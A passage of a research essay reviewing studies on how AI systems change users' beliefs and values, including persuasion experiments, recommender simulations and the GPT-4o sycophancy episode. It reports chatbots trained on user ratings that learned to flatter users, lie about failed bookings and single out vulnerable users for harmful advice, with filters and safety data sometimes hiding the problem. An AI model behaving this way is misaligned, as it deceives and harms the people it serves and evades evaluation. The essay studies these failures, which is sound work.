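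Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar effect with conspiracy theories. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Participants whose model promoted a theory rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than participants whose model argued against one. This suggests that users' ratings may not reveal when a model is misleading them.

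Hackenburg and colleagues also measured generosity, which is closer to moral concern than a policy rating. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. So an AI system can persuade people to give their own money to help strangers, at least when the sum is small and the request comes straight after the conversation.

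### How long the changes last

The longest follow-up on moral judgments in these experiments is about two weeks, but the political experiments tracked participants for longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

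Judging by these numbers, the fading seems to slow down over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about a seventh of the AI's effect did. The two studies used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough. If most of a change disappears within weeks but a small part stays, those small parts could add up to a lasting shift when an adviser talks to citizens regularly. None of these studies repeated an open conversation often enough to test this.

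### Whether warnings protect people

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. All participants then talked with a model instructed to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable further difference.

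The model usually argued against people's starting position, so some of the change may have been the ordinary drift towards the middle that complicates the Hong Kong experiment. A warning would not stop that drift, so the warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in another experiment that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before the conversation also reduced the chatbot's effect.

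The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but Orchinik and Rand leave open whether it would also make people resist accurate information. If it did, warned citizens in the refugee adviser's case might dismiss not only a false report about refugees but also a true report that machines took the jobs they blame refugees for taking.

Restricting what the system may say is more selective. Costello and colleagues found that an instruction to provide only accurate information made a model far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and that later corrections could reverse the damage. However, accuracy offers little defence against moral influence, since the chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments could change how people judged dilemmas by reasoning about them, without making a false claim. It is also unclear what to warn people about in such cases, because a chatbot that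 reasons consistently from moral rules may have no hidden purpose to disclose.

### Half of the loop at a time

None of these experiments used the changed attitudes to train the system that had changed them. Keswani and colleagues trained models on people's moral choices, but the models had not influenced those choices. The persuasion experiments changed people's answers but did not retrain the chatbots. None of the experiments measured how much weight people give to outsiders' interests, though the donations and the ratings of favouritism come closest.

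The results of Lyu and colleagues' second study suggest how feedback could make a developer's belief about public values self-fulfilling. Suppose a developer had believed that the public cared mainly about moral rules, released the rule-based chatbot, and surveyed its users soon after their conversations. Those users would have scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules than people without a chatbot, which would have seemed to confirm the belief. A developer who started from the opposite belief would also have found support for it in such a survey.

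It is less clear whether conversation could drive attitudes to an extreme, as happened in the worked illustration with k = 1.5, where people who started above the middle had to keep moving up. Several of these experiments instead argued against people's existing views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people that used GPT-4 to try both to strengthen and to weaken their attitudes, and it only weakened them. If that holds for moral concern, a chatbot could weaken strong views more easily than it could make mild ones strong. But Lyu and colleagues' chatbots did move people away from the average, in different directions.

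Researchers could test the whole loop with existing methods. A third of participants would use an assistant that reasons from an estimate of their moral views, updated every week from their latest answers to moral questions. Another third would use the same kind of assistant with a fixed estimate, and the rest would have no assistant. The last group's answers would show how much people's moral judgments change without an assistant. If the updated estimates kept matching people's answers while those answers moved steadily away from the last group's, the assistants would be helping to create the views they appeared to be learning.

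## What systems do to their users in training and deployment

Most of the chatbots in those experiments changed people's views because researchers had set them up to do so. A system that learns from people's approval gets no such instruction, but it may still change the people who rate it, either because training rewards the change or as a side effect. It can also win approval without changing anyone, by telling people what they want to hear.

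Suppose the refugee adviser's news app learns from what readers tap on. If it gives readers who already fear refugees the frightening stories they want, it flatters them. If readers become more afraid but tap no more than before, the change in their attitudes is a side effect. If frightened readers tap more, and training therefore favours whatever frightened them, the app changes attitudes because training rewarded the change.

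| Finding | What a study has to show |
|---|---|
| Flattery | The system agrees with what people already think or want |
| Side effect | People's attitudes come to differ from those of similar people who did not use the system |
| Rewarded change | The change itself raises the system's score, and training makes the system cause more of it |

One app could do all of these, since agreeing with a fearful reader may deepen the fear, and deeper fear may bring more taps.

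### Recommenders with simulated users

Changes in users that increase a system's reward are easiest to demonstrate in a simulation, where researchers know exactly what the users want at every step. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. The users gradually adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected to see, because such tastes were easier to satisfy. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

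One recommender learned to maximise engagement over the long run, while a myopic one learned to maximise it only at the next step. The table scores the choices each recommender led users to make by their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if recommendations had been random. Random recommendations served as a rough no-AI baseline.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
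|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by drawing users together in one region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but much less, and only as a side effect, because it got no credit for what users did later. The long-term recommender was rewarded for its additional push.

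Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized recommender on the sum of all three scores. It kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but engagement fell by about 30%. They describe this drop as slight, though it might matter more to a company that sells advertising.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. They used this model both to train recommenders and to evaluate them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly. For the penalised recommender trained this way, it estimated a combined score of 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For the unpenalised one, it estimated 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on these estimates would have underestimated the damage most for the recommender that did the most damage.

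Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will have this property. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a recommender that acts on such an incentive, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders have one.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

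| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish they already had, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish | Flattery |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Flattery |
| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks so that undecided users would try it | Rewarded change |
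| Booking | Not hearing that a booking had failed | Lie about the booking, or talk them out of the trip | Deception and rewarded change |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

The advice setting comes closest to the problem with the refugee adviser. Those users had not made up their minds, and the chatbot earned better ratings later by influencing what they decided. But it changed a decision about something like smoking, which is quite different from changing a user's moral concern. Williams and colleagues also call this setting unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action had a good experience.

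In the therapy setting, too, not every user would realistically reward bad advice, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Each conversation began with background about the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The same model gave opposite answers to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for this trait. Removing the hint about gullibility did not prevent the targeting, because the model could use other differences in the background.

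This sort of targeting would be hard to notice in national data. If the adviser's news app destroyed all concern for refugees among 2% of citizens and had no effect on anyone else, average concern would fall only from 40% to 39.2%.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful. But it scored better on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, so the remedy made the problem harder to see. The tests were already poor at detecting it. When 2% of users were gameable and no remedy was used, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

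In the other, a second language model read the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could enter the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to raise doubts about the trip, which the filter had trouble recognising as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

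These experiments provide little evidence on whether planning further ahead makes influence worse, as the theory of influence incentives predicts. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and the chatbot was not much more harmful than with one or two steps.

### When only the reward model changes

Later work has studied iterative training more closely. Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually first build a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. In iterative training, they keep retraining the reward model on ratings of the chatbot's latest answers, so those answers affect how the reward model scores later ones.

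Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that a chatbot that took this into account would maximise

effective reward = predicted reward + the answer's effect on future predicted rewards

Standard training leaves out the second term. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. The researchers add back an approximation of the missing term. They tested this correction over 500 rounds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then had another language model compare the corrected model's answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained the standard way. Excluding ties, the corrected model won 63% of comparisons when the correction used the true preferences, and 55% when it estimated them from changes in the reward model.

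A language model with fixed preferences stood in for human raters and supplied the "true preferences". The experiment therefore tests a changing reward model but not changing people, which limits how far the remedy can be trusted. Taking the future into account helps here because raters with fixed preferences will eventually expose an overrated answer. If raters could instead come to like the answers they kept getting, as Bob comes to like conspiracy theories, they might never expose it. A chatbot that looked ahead could then gain by changing the raters.

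### A flattering update to ChatGPT

The best-known failure in a deployed system involved flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users by praising them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

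The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

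Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. It therefore checked the model partly with the same sort of user approval that had helped to cause the problem.

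In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help if users tire of flattery, but a long-term target also rewarded the simulated recommender for changing its users.

OpenAI published no measurements of users' attitudes before and after the update, so the episode can't show whether anyone's views changed. Flattery has persisted since. Willison quotes Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which reports that the company's chatbot Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

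### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looks for changes in the users themselves. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The model checked each conversation for the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and for signs that this had happened.

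About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. The classifier found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100) and signs of actions that did not fit the user's values in 0.018%. It found no distorted value judgements.

That last result is much weaker than it sounds, because the method relied on what users said in the same conversation, such as that they regretted following Claude's advice. A user whose values had really changed would probably have no regrets, and the data would not include regrets that came a month later.

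Most of the distortion of beliefs began with flattery. Most commonly, users voiced a suspicion, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude confirmed it. Users then built on the confirmation and asked for more, which created a feedback loop within the conversation. In most cases, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. When users sought moral judgements, they repeatedly asked who was right or whether a partner was abusive and accepted the answers, but the potential for distortion usually stayed level. The study had no comparison group, so some of these users might have become just as convinced without Claude.

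The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In this second dataset, the classifier did find some distorted value judgements. Users rated these conversations and those with distorted actions well below average, probably because the signs of such distortion often included regret.

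A chatbot trained directly on these ratings would therefore learn to avoid influence that users regret and to keep influence that they don't notice. The ratings are evidence of an incentive, but they don't show that training has produced this behaviour. A test in the same paper suggests the incentive may be weak in practice. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic preference model, a type of reward model, to choose among them. Choosing by its scores barely changed the share of such answers. The preference model had learned to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it favoured such answers less than users did.

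Real conversations contain the sort of cues the chatbot used in the 2% experiment. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. Not all of these users would reward harmful answers, but a model trained on their ratings could use such signs to tell them apart from other users.

### What feeds do to political attitudes

Field experiments on social media have comparison groups, so they can show whether a system changes people's attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 Americans used X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. After three days with unaltered feeds, a browser extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic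 behaviour either up or down.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards people in the opposing party than those with unchanged feeds, and participants who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. In both cases, the margin of error is almost as large as the effect. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. Anger rose or fell by about five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

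The experiment shows that the order of a feed can change people's warmth towards political opponents, which is closer to concern for outsiders than most of what these studies measure. The change was a side effect of an order the researchers chose, and no system learned from the result. Engagement did not change significantly, so the experiment gives no clear sign that a platform would gain by making people hostile. It doesn't rule this out either, because people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. That difference could be chance, but it would matter to a platform if it were real.

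In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, they asked the users about politics.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
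| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

Those who switched to the algorithm were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The survey did not measure whether they cared less about immigrants.

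The effect was one-sided because the algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds even without it. In the time-ordered feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think this also explains why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. But users who had chosen the time-ordered feed before the study may have differed in personality from those who hadn't, which could partly explain why the effect was one-sided.

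This is a mild form of lock-in, and it would make the no-AI baseline hard to measure. A government might turn off its adviser's news app for two months to see what citizens thought without it, find no change, and conclude that the app had no influence. But the citizens it surveyed would still be following the sources the app had led them to.

X's algorithm raised engagement and, at least as a side effect, changed users' attitudes. The experiment leaves open whether the algorithm was rewarded for changing them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the other feed, so engagement could have risen even if attitudes had not changed. To show that the change was rewarded, researchers would need evidence that users became more engaged because their views had shifted, and that the algorithm had learned from this. The size of the effect on attitudes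 may also depend on the platform's owner and on the year.

The two experiments on X produced different results on hostility between parties. One likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to cause it, while X's algorithm makes many changes at once, including adding more entertainment.

### Systems that change actual security

None of these studies measures how people's attitudes change when a system alters their actual security, for example by directing police patrols or allocating housing. The systems influenced people almost entirely through information. In the conversations with Claude, information also affected how secure users felt, since some became convinced that people were stalking them. A few acted on such beliefs and lost money or relationships or got into legal trouble, which made them less secure in fact. The researchers did not measure whether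 these users then cared less about other people.

Rewarded changes in users' attitudes would be harder to identify in a system that controlled policing than in a news feed, because people want safety anyway. Suppose the refugee adviser drives out the border town's gang and approval of its work rises from 50% to 70%. Perhaps 15 of those 20 points come from residents who are glad the shooting has stopped, and the other five from residents who, now that they feel safe, have also come to like the adviser's plan to house refugees in the empty flats. Only those five points reflect a change in attitudes towards refugees, but training on approval would reward all 20. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking residents to rate the housing plan before and after the gang left, and asking the same of residents in a similar town where the gang had stayed.
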